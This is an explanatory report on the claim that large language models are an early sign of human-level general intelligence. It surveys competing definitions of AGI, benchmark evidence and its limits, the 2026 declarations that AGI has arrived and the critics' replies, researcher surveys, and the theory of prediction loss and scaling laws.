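# Are language models an early sign of human-level general intelligence? The "canary in the coal mine" claim and its evidence

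## What the claim says and where it comes from

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict missing or next words. In *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning* (2022), Christopher Manning, a linguist and computer scientist at Stanford University, reported "a sense of optimism" in his field that such models marked "the emergence of knowledge-imbued systems that have a degree of general intelligence". Later that year, Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer quoted his sentence in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022) and wrote that he saw language models as "a canary in the coal mine of general human-level AI".

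Miners used to carry canaries underground because bad air made the birds collapse before the men did. Here the canary stands for an early sign, without the implication of danger. An early sign is an observation that makes the later arrival of human-level general intelligence more likely. General intelligence here means competence across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an artificial system that has this competence at about the human level. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni had earlier used "canaries" to mean milestones that would warn of human-level AI.

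The "canary" label comes from Mitchell and Krakauer, and it is stronger than the Manning text they applied it to. Manning wrote of "a degree" of general intelligence, and they added "human-level". He was also reporting a mood in the field. His sentence closes a short history of language processing by computer, just after he explains that since 2018 researchers could train one model on raw text and then easily adapt it to many kinds of language tasks, and that interest in the field had exploded as a result. He partly shared the view himself. He ends the essay by predicting that these models will give people "their first glimpses of a more general form of artificial intelligence" in the coming decade, but one sentence earlier he expects them to remain limited, "lacking a human-level ability for careful logical or causal reasoning".

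The word "degree" fits Manning's argument that someone can partly understand a meaning. Someone who has only heard that a shehnai is a kind of Indian oboe understands the word a little, and someone who has held one understands it better. By that measure, language models do learn meanings, though often very incomplete ones.

In September 2021, half a year before his essay, an expert panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) that included Mitchell took a more sober view. It classed every leading AI application as narrow, meaning that it excels at specific tasks. AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?* gives the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A general method produced AlphaGo, but the program could only play Go. The panel did call models of the kind used for language a promising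 tool for building something more general.

### How the models work, and what has changed since GPT-3

In the first stage of training, which researchers call pretraining, the software hides a word in a text and the model predicts it. Given "I really enjoyed reading your...", an example from AI100, a good model assigns a high probability to "book" or "article" and a low one to "coffee" or "bicycle". The software compares these probabilities with the actual word and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the network to improve its next guess in a similar context. No one has to label the text, because the hidden word is the answer. After billions of such steps, in Manning's account, the network has accumulated a general knowledge of the language and the world. He called word prediction a universal task because every kind of knowledge helps with it.

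Pretrained models once needed further training on labelled examples of the exact task they would be used for. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, did not need this for many tasks. Instead, the user writes a prompt containing a description of the task or a few worked examples, and the network itself does not change. For example, if the prompt lists three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, the model continues with the French for the fourth. The same model could therefore take on tasks nobody had trained it for, which set it apart from AlphaGo.

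The systems of 2026 differ from GPT-3 in training and software as well as size. Developers train models further to follow instructions. They also reward good results to train models to work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. Models trained this way are called reasoning models. Developers also build software around a model that lets it search, run programs, act on a computer and call other AI systems. A model that carries out tasks this way is called an agent.

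*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, argues that testers should evaluate the whole system, because developers often do not disclose its parts and the parts may not be separable anyway. The paper acknowledges a drawback, which is that the intelligence testers attribute to a model then depends on its harness, the software around it during a test, as if a person became more intelligent on picking up a calculator. Manning was writing about networks that had learned by predicting text, but when an agent of 2026 solves a hard problem, its success may come from pretraining, from later training by reward or from its tools, and the result alone does not show which.

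Much of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) lists among their advantages that they are the same for everyone and inexpensive to run many times. A typical language item gives two sentences and asks whether the second follows from the first. By 2022, Google's PaLM model often matched or outperformed people on the standard sets of such items. Mitchell and Krakauer were unimpressed by test names such as "commonsense reasoning", which presuppose that only a system with humanlike understanding could do well.

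### Three claims under one label

People who discuss the canary often slide between three claims:

1. Partial generality: the models have some degree of general intelligence.
2. Forerunner: the models are forerunners of human-level general intelligence.
3. Arrival: the models already have human-level general intelligence.

Manning reports a belief that language models are partly general. In Mitchell and Krakauer's canary metaphor, the models are a forerunner of general intelligence. According to George Musser (2026) in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, OpenAI said in September 2026 that AGI may have arrived or become imminent with its new model, Astra.

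A system can be partly general without being a forerunner of AGI, since a technique can work across many tasks and still stall far below the human level. A narrow system can be a forerunner too, because its success could make AGI more likely if it showed that the underlying methods were improving fast. The forerunner claim also has a modest and an ambitious version. The modest version is that the success of language models makes AGI more likely, whatever engineers eventually build it from. The ambitious version, which Mitchell and Krakauer sum up in the slogan "Scale is all you need", is that larger language models with more training data, perhaps including images and sound, will themselves reach AGI.

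The same set of test scores can support the claim that language models are partly general and contradict the claim that they have reached human-level general intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The paper takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from about a century of ability tests, and makes each worth 10 points out of 100. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, 7 out of 10 for reasoning about novel problems, and 0 for storing new information in long-term memory.

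It is hard to call a system with those marks narrow, but it plainly falls short of general intelligence under this definition, which requires 100 points. Hendrycks and colleagues add that even a system with 90 points would suffer from a form of amnesia if it scored none for memory storage. It is less clear how the scores bear on the forerunner claim. A gain of thirty points in about two years is fast, but none of it came from memory storage, where both models scored 0, and two models are weak evidence of a trend. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weighting is a choice, and different graders could reach different totals. The project's site lists scores for only these two models, so the 57 is not a measurement of the systems of late 2026.

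### What would count as human-level general intelligence

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to differing definitions. The term has been ambiguous from the start. As Burnell and colleagues recount, Mark Gubrud first used it in 1997 for systems that rival or surpass the human brain and can be used in nearly any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg independently coined it in 2001 for a book in which AGI also meant the ability to learn to solve problems that were unknown when the system was created. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) arranges today's definitions on the same range, from those based on what a system can do to those based on how well it learns.

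OpenAI's 2018 Charter defined AGI by economic value, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To meet this definition, systems would have to do most paid work better than people, with little supervision. Perfect exam scores would not be enough. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly also considered a threshold of $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reject such economic measures because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes new OpenAI principles that place less emphasis on AGI than the Charter did.

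Definitions by breadth and depth require a system to match people across a range of abilities, so a single large gap is enough to fail. These definitions differ on which people the system must match. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the well-educated adult. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing the system with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, on ten faculties including perception, learning, memory and social cognition. A system above the sample's median on all ten would match at least half of these adults, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost all of them.

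An earlier DeepMind framework, "Levels of AGI", compares AI with skilled adults instead. According to the summary in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), "competent" AGI performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks and "expert" AGI at the 90th, while systems of about 2024 reached only the "emerging" level below both. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, notes that the framework's 2025 update kept that rating. He explains that the framework uses the stricter comparison because employers fill most jobs with specialists rather than people picked at random.

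These authors also disagree about workarounds. Burnell and colleagues would test a system together with its built-in tools, so a system that kept notes on past work could presumably earn credit for memory. Hendrycks and colleagues count the use of very long inputs in place of lasting memory as one of the "capability contortions" that mask a weakness without removing it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points to another gap in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which does not state whether it is enough for a system to perform when prompted.

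Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, meaning how much skill it acquires relative to the prior knowledge and experience it starts from. He uses chess as an example. Nobody is born knowing the game, so a strong human player must have used a general ability to learn it, and could have used that ability to learn much else. A program may owe its strength to its programmers' knowledge or to unlimited practice, in which case playing chess well is little evidence that it could learn other things. To meet Chollet's standard, a system would have to learn tasks that were new to both it and its developers, across the range of things people do, about as efficiently as a person. High scores on published benchmarks would not be enough, since developers can prepare for them. The AI researcher Joscha Bach applies a similar standard to current models. He told Musser that a truly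 intelligent system would have read far less than people have and would learn much better.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig use a much less demanding definition, and said in 2023 that AGI was already here. They treat generality as separate from the level of intelligence. Musser illustrates this with a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. The definition requires only that a model can do an open-ended range of things nobody directly trained it to do, and the models of 2023 met it. By this standard, saying that a model is partly general is nearly the same as saying that AGI has arrived, so language models are no longer an early sign of something still to come.

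### Brittleness and unhumanlike errors

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus includes reliability in his definition of AGI. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes him describing AGI as flexible and general, "with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". Under that definition, the two weaknesses that Mitchell and Krakauer found in the models of 2022, "brittleness and unhumanlike errors", count directly against the claim that AGI has arrived. How they bear on the other two claims is less obvious.

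Brittleness is a large loss of performance after a change to the task that should not matter. Mitchell and Krakauer illustrate it with BERT, an early language model from Google that came close to human scores on a test of reasoning about arguments. In one item, the argument is that felons should be allowed to vote because a person who stole a car at 17 should not be barred from full citizenship for life. The model has to pick which statement fits the argument, that grand theft auto is a felony or that it is not. A research group then discovered that words such as "not" in the statements helped to predict the right answer. When the group altered the items to remove this cue, BERT dropped to roughly the level of guessing, although the change would not have affected a person who was following the arguments.

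BERT had relied on a shortcut, a regularity in the test items that gives the right answer without the ability the test is meant to measure. So its near-human score was never evidence of partial generality. The discovery also casts doubt on good scores elsewhere. Mitchell and Krakauer think it likely that many subtle shortcuts remain undetected and that larger models have far more capacity to exploit them. But BERT is tiny by the standards of 2026, and the collapse of its score does not show how current models would perform. Mitchell and Krakauer also leave open whether it would still make sense to call correlations spurious if, on a vast scale, they ever produced abilities equivalent to human understanding.

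An unhumanlike error is a mistake that people of comparable overall skill would rarely make, or a pattern of mistakes unlike theirs. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) breaks down the scores from Hendrycks and colleagues, in which GPT-4 gets 100 out of 100 for writing but 0 for recognising letters and decoding words. In people these abilities come together, so a teacher who reads a good essay can safely assume that its author knows the alphabet, but the same assumption about GPT-4 would have been wrong. Testers can try only some tasks and have to infer general intelligence from the results. Every such mismatch makes that inference less safe when the tests are human-style ones.

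The models may still have general ability of some other kind, and Mitchell and Krakauer allow for "a new, nonhuman form of understanding". The errors also don't always last. GPT-5 scored 100 for letters as well as for writing, while its score for long-term memory storage stayed at 0. A failure that disappears within two years is weak evidence against the forerunner claim, but it would be much stronger evidence if it lasted through several generations of models.

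## Who has made the claim, who rejects it, and what surveys of researchers show

Between 2021 and 2026, advocates went from claiming that language models were partly general to claiming that AGI had arrived. In 2021 a Google researcher argued that a chatbot understood many of the things it talked about. By September 2026 the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of Nvidia were both saying that AGI was here. Some critics deny only that AGI has arrived, while others deny that language models lead to it at all or object to the term itself.

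### From LaMDA to GPT-6 Astra

In December 2021, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google wrote about LaMDA, a language model that the company had trained further on dialogue. According to Mitchell and Krakauer, LaMDA's conversation convinced him that such systems "in a very real sense understand a wide range of concepts". In June 2022 he wrote in The Economist that neural networks were "making strides towards consciousness". That August he complained of "AI denialism" among people who rejected such claims.

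Conversation is weak evidence because people readily attribute understanding to anything that talks. Researchers call this the Eliza effect, after a simple 1960s chatbot that fooled some of its users. *The Model Is The Message*, a Noema essay about LaMDA, points out that Eliza gave scripted responses, while LaMDA composed new sentences during the conversation. But the essay also concedes that LaMDA's apparent personality came largely from the user's prompt, so what the model wrote about itself was poor evidence of what it was. LaMDA is now several generations out of date, and advocates rely more on hard exams and research problems than on chat.

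In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig claimed in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that language models had already reached general intelligence. They listed five ways in which that year's models were general: the models could discuss any topic that people had written about online, perform many kinds of task, process images and sound as well as text, work in dozens of languages, and take on a new task from a description or a few examples. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought the last ability was especially important.

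Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared these models to ENIAC, the slow and unreliable 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. The comparison is helpful but too generous to the models. A machine that can loop and branch can run any program, given enough time and memory. Nobody has shown anything similar for a trained language model, which may keep failing at a task however long it runs. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig point out that a suitable arrangement of neural networks can perform the same calculations as any computer program. This implies that a capable network exists, but not that training will find it.

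The essay gives four reasons why others were reluctant to agree: scepticism about the tests, commitment to rival theories of intelligence, a belief that humans or living things are special, and worry about the economic consequences. Only scepticism about the tests is a direct reason to doubt the conclusion, and the essay largely endorses it. We assume that a person who passes a law exam can handle related questions too, but developers often tune a model to the exam. The other three reasons mostly explain why people might resist the conclusion whether or not it was true.

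Agüera y Arcas and Norvig draw a useful distinction between two objections from rival theories. The first is that a system must work in a certain way to count as AGI, however well it performs. They reject this, and say that if a system can pass a test without intelligence, someone should fix the test. The second is that a system built the way language models are will not perform well enough. They consider this a fair prediction, which results will confirm or refute.

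In February 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature, answered yes and called the evidence "clear" in its subtitle. Its four authors work at the University of California San Diego, in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science. Erika Johnson explains in an article for the university that their criterion is breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within those domains. They do not require perfection, mastery of every domain, humanlike inner workings or superhuman ability.

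Chen and colleagues offer evidence in three levels of increasing difficulty:

1. Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation.
2. Expert level: gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
3. Superhuman level: revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They judge that the leading models already meet the Turing-test and expert levels, and point out that few people would meet the superhuman one. For the Turing-test level, Johnson cites a March 2025 experiment at the same university, in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans. The judges must therefore have been responding to something other than whether a participant was human, and style is an obvious candidate.

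The expert level is better evidence, but Chen and co-authors compare models with individual people. Chen writes of large language models (LLMs) that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". This standard answers the objection that models don't know everything, since nobody does. It is a weaker answer to the objection that models lack something almost everyone has, such as memory storage, on which GPT-5 scored zero.

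Two of their replies to objections have similar limits. They answer the complaint that models make things up by saying that people have false memories and biases too. This addresses the fact that models make errors, but not the fact that some of those errors are unlike human ones. They answer the complaint that models have no body by pointing to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. But Hawking grew up with the use of his body, so his case shows only that a mind can do without movement once it has developed.

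The linguist Emily Bender objects to such arguments on moral grounds. In lecture slides, Bender (2026) lists the Nature comment as a recent example of using disabled people's experiences to assert the humanity of AI. She had made the same criticism of Agüera y Arcas, whose 2021 post likened language models to Deafblind people. She thinks the analogy dehumanises Deafblind people by comparing them to something plainly not human. She adds that he cannot show that the models have inner lives and relationships as people do.

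OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people looking back in a couple of years might decide that AGI was created "about this time", perhaps with this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes a more definite statement he made elsewhere: "For me personally, I do think we're there." A few days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived".

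The AGI Society notes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold for AGI. Under the definition that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig use, AGI had already arrived three years before the announcement. Hendrycks and colleagues have not published a score for Astra under their own definition. Brockman did point to Astra's skill at operating a computer and its high score on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar environments, but the foundation that runs the test said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

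According to a Chinese account of the press briefing, Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a reporter asked Brockman whether he was formally declaring AGI. He answered that the term was no longer connected with OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a concept of mission or spirit. Information Age, an Australian technology publication, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI "a very poorly defined" term and an "irrelevant marketing term", though he also said that it was "sort of" here, or close.

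By November there were claims on both sides. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* took a middle position after its author tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before the public launch. The author defined AGI as an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer. By that standard, the author judged the model "almost" AGI, but found that it still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks, though no longer because of simple errors or invented facts. The evidence is the author's own trials, including one in which the model turned a tiny keyboard into a game console. The definition leaves out the physical world, dealing with other people and, as the author admits, most actual jobs.

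Elon Musk went further and claimed superintelligence, an intelligence well beyond the human level. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 19th-century problem, and said he had completed the proof with Claude. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) points out that Musk named no model and gave no specific evidence in his post. If the proof is correct, it would be a serious candidate for the superhuman level in the Nature comment, but it would still be one achievement in mathematics, by a person and a model working together.

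### The case against

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied to Musk within hours. According to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), he asked why there were still no cars that could drive themselves under all conditions. Most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, he wrote, while companies have billions of hours of data. He added that no robot could come close to what an eight-year-old can do without training, and called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence".

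One user objected that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training, but hardly any of it was in driving. The teenager reuses general abilities to learn a new skill quickly, which is close to what Chollet means by intelligence. LeCun's examples are therefore evidence against the claim that general intelligence has arrived, if the definition includes learning efficiency or physical skill. They are much weaker evidence under a definition like One Useful Thing's, which only covers work on a computer.

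In 2022 LeCun had also rejected the ambitious version of the forerunner claim, writing with the philosopher Jacob Browning that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence". This prediction remains largely untested because developers now train many models on images and sound as well as text, and use rewards to train them to solve problems. Even if one of these systems reached AGI, LeCun and Browning could still be right about language alone.

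Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, doubts that Astra matches all human cognitive abilities. He confidently predicted to Information Age that there are "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at", but did not name an example. If he is right, Astra fails any definition of AGI that requires every human ability, but this would not count against the claim that language models are an early sign of AGI. Walsh also expects that there will never be a single test for AGI, because the word "general" covers too much.

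Gary Marcus attacked the Nature comment in a short response in the same journal and in a longer version online. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the meaning of AGI, which they argue used to be robust and flexible competence across many environments, including new ones. They cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a broad range of environments. They think benchmark scores cannot establish such competence, because developers increasingly train models on the benchmarks or on closely similar data.

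Their deeper objection is that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them and could then do so with new photographs, but nobody would conclude from this that the pigeons could reason flexibly. They also describe a 2025 study, co-written by Quattrociocchi, in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to give confident answers.

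Legg and Hutter's definition measures what an agent achieves, not how it does so, so a critic who relies on it can't also fault a system just for reaching the right answer in an unhuman way. The news study gives Quattrociocchi and colleagues stronger evidence for their objection about process, because it shows a case where the different process led to different behaviour. But the study covers only one kind of judgement, and models older than those of late 2026. Quattrociocchi and colleagues' list of weaknesses, which includes trouble with long chains of reasoning, also predates Astra.

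Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage published a list of ten very different tasks and said that completing at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus pointed to this list when he responded to Huang, according to the AGI Society. Naming the tasks in advance is more useful for settling the matter because it leaves a critic less room to change the standard later.

In another reply in Nature, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) argues that Chen and colleagues wrongly treat people and language models as black boxes to be judged by their outputs. He says we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation for what they do, but we can explain what language models do because engineers built them and know that they work by statistically optimising word prediction. In his view, establishing AGI would require showing that this mechanism could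 not fully account for the system's behaviour.

Vannacci allows that AGI is possible in principle, but this test seems to exclude every machine that people could build, because the mechanism of any computer program will account for its behaviour at some level of description. It would also imply that humans would stop counting as intelligent once neuroscientists had fully explained the brain. Engineers can know how they trained a network without knowing what it learned. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the Nature comment, told Johnson, "we do not understand why we were successful."

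Bender (2026) goes further than the other critics and rejects the vocabulary itself. In the reference article *Artificial Intelligence*, she argues that "AI" has never named a coherent set of technologies and was a marketing term from its first use in a grant proposal. She regards human "intelligence" as equally ill-defined. If she is right, no test result could support the claim that language models are partly general, that they are a forerunner of general intelligence, or that they have already reached it, because all three claims are badly formed.

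Her more specific complaint is about the word "general", which researchers use in several senses. It can mean that a system works on data its developers didn't use, that one type of algorithm suits many tasks, or that an algorithm learns as flexibly as a person. Good results on a large or varied benchmark have encouraged researchers to claim generality they have not established. Bender sees the same mistake in claims about reasoning, where people extrapolate from a finite set of test questions without a theory of how the system gets its answers.

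That warning is sound, and it applies to the olympiad medals cited in the Nature comment as much as to older benchmarks. Another of her arguments is less effective against language models. She says that programs for folding proteins, playing chess and translating languages are separate systems, and that putting them under one name creates an illusion of flexible learning. But a single language model can translate, write programs and solve mathematical problems, so its range doesn't come from grouping separate systems under one name.

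*Turing cycles* (2026), a philosophical blog post written in reply, makes the narrower point that Chen and colleagues begin with general intelligence and then slip into speaking of artificial general intelligence. In this report's terms, they shift from claiming partial generality to claiming that human-level general intelligence has arrived.

Mitchell remains a critic, but in "Jagged Intelligence", a 2026 essay in *The Yale Review*, she accepts that AI systems can greatly assist or even replace human intelligence in some domains. She objects that their puzzling failures "have not gone away as these systems have progressed". A model may exceed human performance in advanced mathematics and then fail at an elementary problem, or answer a question correctly in one wording and not in another. She concludes that if the models have an internal picture of the world, it is unlike ours.

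This conflicts with the impression reported in One Useful Thing that simple errors are no longer the main problem. Mitchell relies partly on studies of older models, and the newsletter relies on one user's experience with the newest, so neither settles how common such errors are in late 2026. Mitchell's essay also describes some scholars' view that comparing language models to people is misleading. They see the models as a cultural technology, like writing or the library, which gives people access to knowledge that others have accumulated, so an IQ test makes no more sense for a model than for a library. The library comparison fits a model that answers questions better than it fits an agent that carries out a long task on a computer.

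### How much the declarations are worth

Someone's claim that AGI has arrived is good evidence only if they would be unlikely to make it if it were false. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's claim is weak evidence by this standard because his company sells the chips used to train the models. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, with 400,000 more to come, according to Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that this was his second such declaration of the year. In the first, he cited the popularity of AI agents. He may be right, but his statement adds very little to the evidence from test results.

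OpenAI has a commercial interest as well. It was preparing to sell shares to the public when Brockman spoke, and Walsh told Information Age that the company needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. Huxiu reports that a fixed term has replaced the provisions in OpenAI's contract that gave AGI consequences. Announcing AGI therefore commits OpenAI to less than it once would have, which makes an announcement less informative.

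Even the company's own figures need checking. According to Live Science, OpenAI changed Astra's published hallucination rate (the share of answers containing invented facts) from 4.2% to 2.0% after the launch, then changed it back. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford University, attributed such changes to repeated testing under slightly different conditions to get the best score.

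However, Brockman may be confident partly because he knows about models that outsiders have not seen. In the same month, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a major open question about the equations of fluid flow, and said it came from an unreleased model more capable than Astra. But the AGI Society rightly warns against crediting Astra with another model's work.

The critics also have reputations at stake. Marcus has argued publicly that neural networks need additional machinery for manipulating symbols, and LeCun would have to retract a very strong prediction if a model trained on language alone reached the human level. Such interests make a person's verdict predictable, as financial interests do. The Nature comment did not come from an AI company, which removes one reason to doubt it but doesn't show that its argument is right.

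### The survey of 2022

Polling many researchers avoids relying on a few prominent voices. Mitchell and Krakauer report a 2022 survey of active researchers in natural-language processing, the field that builds systems for working with human language. Of the 480 people who responded, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed that some language model "trained only on text", given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense".

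Even if the 480 respondents had been a random sample of the field, the margin of error would have been about 4.5 percentage points, so the majority could have been on either side. Participation was also voluntary, and if researchers with strong opinions were more likely to respond, the result may exaggerate how divided the field was. The survey does show that many specialists stood on each side in 2022, when Manning was reporting optimism.

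The statement was also much weaker than the canary claim. It concerned what some model could do in principle and required only "non-trivial" understanding, so Manning's own view, that models learn meanings incompletely, would be enough to justify agreeing. We can't infer from respondents' answers whether they believed the canary claim. A respondent might have agreed but still expected language models to stall far below the human level, or disagreed because text was insufficient but expected a model trained on images as well to lead to AGI.

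The result also does not show what researchers think in late 2026. The respondents had not seen today's reasoning models and agents, and the question covers only models trained on text. Asking the question again would usefully show whether researchers had changed their minds about learning from text, but it would leave out much of what developers have added since.

AI researchers may also be the wrong people to survey about when AGI will arrive. Mitchell has raised this doubt in a talk with historical examples of overconfident AI experts, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan agreed with her in Princeton CITP's *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*. People who build language models know a lot about how they work, but they don't necessarily know how quickly the remaining problems will be solved or what a teacher's or doctor's job involves.

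The wording of the question would matter at least as much. If a survey asked whether AGI had arrived but didn't define the term, Norvig could say yes and Hendrycks no, even if they agreed about everything a particular model can do.

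## Whether predicting text can build general knowledge: theory and studies of model internals

The usual theoretical argument that word prediction could lead to general intelligence starts with Manning's observation that it is a universal task, though Manning admits that filling in missing words looks trivial, "a kind of humorless Mad Libs". It is hard to think of any knowledge that would never help with the task. Grammar helps a model choose between "is" and "are", history helps it complete a sentence about where Abraham Lincoln was born, and knowing what freezers do helps it predict what will happen to ice cream in one.

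The network that makes these predictions is usually a transformer. It represents each word as a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a word's vector with a weighted mixture of the vectors for other words, so "freezer" can influence a prediction many words later. Developers don't program in any grammar or facts, but according to research that Manning cites, some of it his own, transformers learn to represent the grammatical structure of sentences because this improves their predictions.

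If every kind of knowledge improves prediction, then a model that predicts better should generally know more. How much we can conclude from this depends on what "better" means.

### Loss and scaling laws

Researchers measure prediction with a number called the loss, which falls as the model gives higher probabilities to the words that actually come next. Take a text of n words, and let p₁ be the probability the model gave to the first word, p₂ to the second, and so on. The loss in bits per word is:

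L = −(log₂ p₁ + log₂ p₂ + … + log₂ pₙ) / n

A model's loss on a word is 0 bits if it gave the word a probability of 1, 1 bit if the probability was 1/2, and 3 bits if it was 1/8. Suppose a text begins "Ice cream put in a freezer" and continues "will freeze", and a model gives "will" a probability of 1/2 and "freeze" a probability of 1/8. Its average loss on these two words is (1 + 3) / 2 = 2 bits per word. If the model learns more about freezers and raises the probability of "freeze" to 1/2, the average drops to (1 + 1) / 2 = 1 bit per word.

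Gwern's 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a response to GPT-3, describes what a model learns as its loss falls. The figures below are the essay's rough illustrations, in bits per character instead of per word.

| Loss (bits per character) | What the model has learned by then |
| --- | --- |
| 8 | Nothing; it treats every character as equally likely |
| about 5 | How common each letter is, and how often spaces occur |
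| 3–4 | Spelling, punctuation and which words exist |
| just under 3 | Which words occur together, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington" |
| about 2 | How to form sentences that mostly make sense |
| 1–2 | How to sound human for a few sentences |
| about 0.7 | How to predict text as well as a person does |

Most of the drop in a model's prediction loss comes early, from things that have little to do with intelligence, and later improvements barely lower it. In one of Gwern's examples, Janelle eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that guesses blindly between "he" and "she" needs one extra bit for that word, which adds less than 0.02 bits per character over a sentence of about 70 characters. A human reader would notice the wrong pronoun at once. If a story calls someone alive and then, ten sentences later, dead, the mistake raises the loss even less. Gwern concludes that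 the last fractions of a bit are the most valuable, because the model has already learned the easy patterns and further gains depend on things like causation, logic and people's motives.

Developers can also estimate in advance how far the loss will fall. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates the loss to the resources used in training. The essay uses this one for GPT-3:

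L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

Here C is the amount of computation in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the computation a machine does in a day at a million billion operations per second. The formula gives a loss of 2.57 for one petaflop/s-day, and the exponent, −0.048, determines how quickly the loss falls as computation grows. This loss is per token (a word or part of a word) and probably uses natural logarithms, so it isn't comparable with the table. GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which gives a loss of 1.73. With a thousand times as much computation, the formula gives 1.24.

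Because the exponent is very small, ten times the computation lowers the loss by only about 10%, and halving the loss would take nearly two million times as much. Whether that is discouraging depends on how much ability each small drop in loss brings, which the formula does not describe.

The formula also cannot hold forever. It implies that the loss would approach zero with unlimited computation, but no amount of knowledge would let anyone predict every word another person writes. Gwern expected the curve to show steeper diminishing returns eventually, and took GPT-3 as evidence that this had not happened yet.

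### The scaling hypothesis

The essay's "strong scaling hypothesis" goes well beyond the scaling law. It holds that once researchers have a network design that works at any size, they can simply train larger versions on enough varied data, and increasingly sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all of it. According to Gwern, DeepMind held a weaker view as of 2020, that AGI needs large networks but researchers must still invent the right algorithms piece by piece.

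Gwern explains why size would produce reasoning instead of better memorisation by describing neural networks as "lazy". The quickest way for a network to predict the sums in internet text is to memorise the common ones, and it could probably store tens of thousands of answers in the space that a general method of addition would take up. But it can't store every sum in a huge collection of text. As the examples increase, the memorised list becomes too big or produces too many errors, and a general method eventually predicts better. A small network, or one trained on little data, doesn't reach that point.

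The same reasoning applies to learning itself. If the text contains enough slightly different tasks, a general procedure for learning a task from a few examples may work better than a separate solution for each task. This could explain why GPT-3, which was 117 times larger than GPT-2, could learn tasks from its prompt even though OpenAI had not designed it to. It could also explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow.

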